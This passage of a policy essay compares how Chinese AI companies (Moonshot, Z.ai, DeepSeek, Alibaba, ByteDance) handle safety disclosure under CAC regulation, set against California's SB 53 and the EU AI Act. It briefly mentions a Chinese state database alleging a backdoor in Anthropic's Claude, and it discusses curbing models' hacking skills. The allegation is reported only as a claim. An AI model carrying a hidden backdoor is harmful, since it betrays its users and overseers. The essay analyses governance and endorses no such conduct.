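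Moonshot's case looks even more suspicious. The draft export controls would ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Eight days after the draft came out, Moonshot announced that it had weakened Kimi's hacking skills. It can't have filtered the data and trained a model of roughly three trillion parameters in that time, so it must have made the decision before the draft was published, though it may have heard what was coming. Weakening those skills would not remove the need for an export licence if the ministries treat a public download as an export, because K3.1 Pro is well above the draft's limit of two trillion parameters.

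The reply is partly right about the timing. Official attention probably made companies more willing to speak, and some may have acted to head off stricter rules. But neither Xi's speech nor TC260's frameworks contained an instruction for Z.ai to delay a model or for Moonshot to publish two scores. The companies had to decide for themselves what a general concern about control meant for a particular release, which fits the complement view much better than the substitution view. A company that behaves well to avoid a new rule is also offering its own conduct as a substitute for regulation, which reverses the redundancy claim that regulation can substitute for company policies.

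The reply is stronger on the narrowness of the companies' measures. Most of the concrete ones concern cyberattacks, which officials also discuss often. But TC260 had raised biological and chemical weapons by September 2025, and the companies did not respond with a series of biology tests. DeepSeek did not commission an outside assessment covering biology and chemistry until late 2026. If the companies had simply been waiting for permission, they should have become equally open about all these dangers. Commercial interest may explain the difference better. Z.ai can sell a model that finds software flaws and present it as a tool for defenders, but there is no comparable market for helping people with pathogens.

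Companies obey quickly when a state body is specific. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) mentions that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after the national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor. Z.ai is a better example for the presumption claim. It switched to the state databases from its own public list of software flaws, which covered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But China has rules on how companies disclose vulnerabilities and no rule against publishing a safety plan.

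### Different conduct under the same regulator

All five companies answer to the CAC and offer public chatbots under the same filing rules. Z.ai trained a model to be better at finding flaws and then delayed releasing its weights, while Moonshot removed the cyber data from its model's training. Alibaba wrote mainly about compliance, and ByteDance began hiring people to work on alignment. Regulation that applies equally to all five can't explain these differences, so it can't fully explain their silence either.

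DeepSeek's change of course supports this. It kept its tests private in 2025 and published a policy at the end of 2026, although China adopted no binding domestic rule on dangerous capabilities in between. But in that time models became much better at hacking, agents caused real incidents, and officials said more about both. In September 2026 Xiao, who works at a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wrote that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had both publicly discussed artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation.

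Regulation could still reduce disclosure at every company, and more at some than at others. Of these companies, Alibaba was the main target of the crackdown, except perhaps for ByteDance, and its safety report stayed close to official requirements. Moonshot, founded after the crackdown, published the most specific figures on a restriction it had imposed on its own model. A milder version of the presumption claim would predict this difference. But with so few companies, it could easily be a coincidence. DeepSeek is as young as Moonshot, yet it took longer to publish anything similar.

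Companies would be just as silent about safety policies if they habitually kept a low profile, faced strong competition or lacked safety staff. The competition, at least, is evident. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a month while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace. A DeepSeek engineer rejected that call because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. A team with that attitude might not promise to pause, however it was regulated.

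### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, which is the opposite of what we would expect if regulation made company plans redundant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks. A developer in California can't answer questions about its safety policy by pointing to the regulator, because the regulator's work begins with that policy.

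The European Union relies less on publication. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which has them write a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. This is close to the private supervision that defenders of the Chinese system have in mind, but the company still has to write the framework. The Act also applies to foreign developers that offer such models in the EU, so a Chinese company could have to write a framework for EU regulators that Chinese regulators have not asked for.

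Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plans before either law applied to them, so the laws don't explain why they first wrote them. Better evidence of the laws' influence is that all three, along with Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. A required plan can still be bad, as xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests.

China therefore differs in what its regulator asks for. The CAC could require companies to report, in the safety assessment they already file, their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their test results and the conditions under which they would withhold a model, much as Zhang and colleagues propose. State oversight would then require Chinese developers to write safety plans, even if the CAC kept them all confidential.
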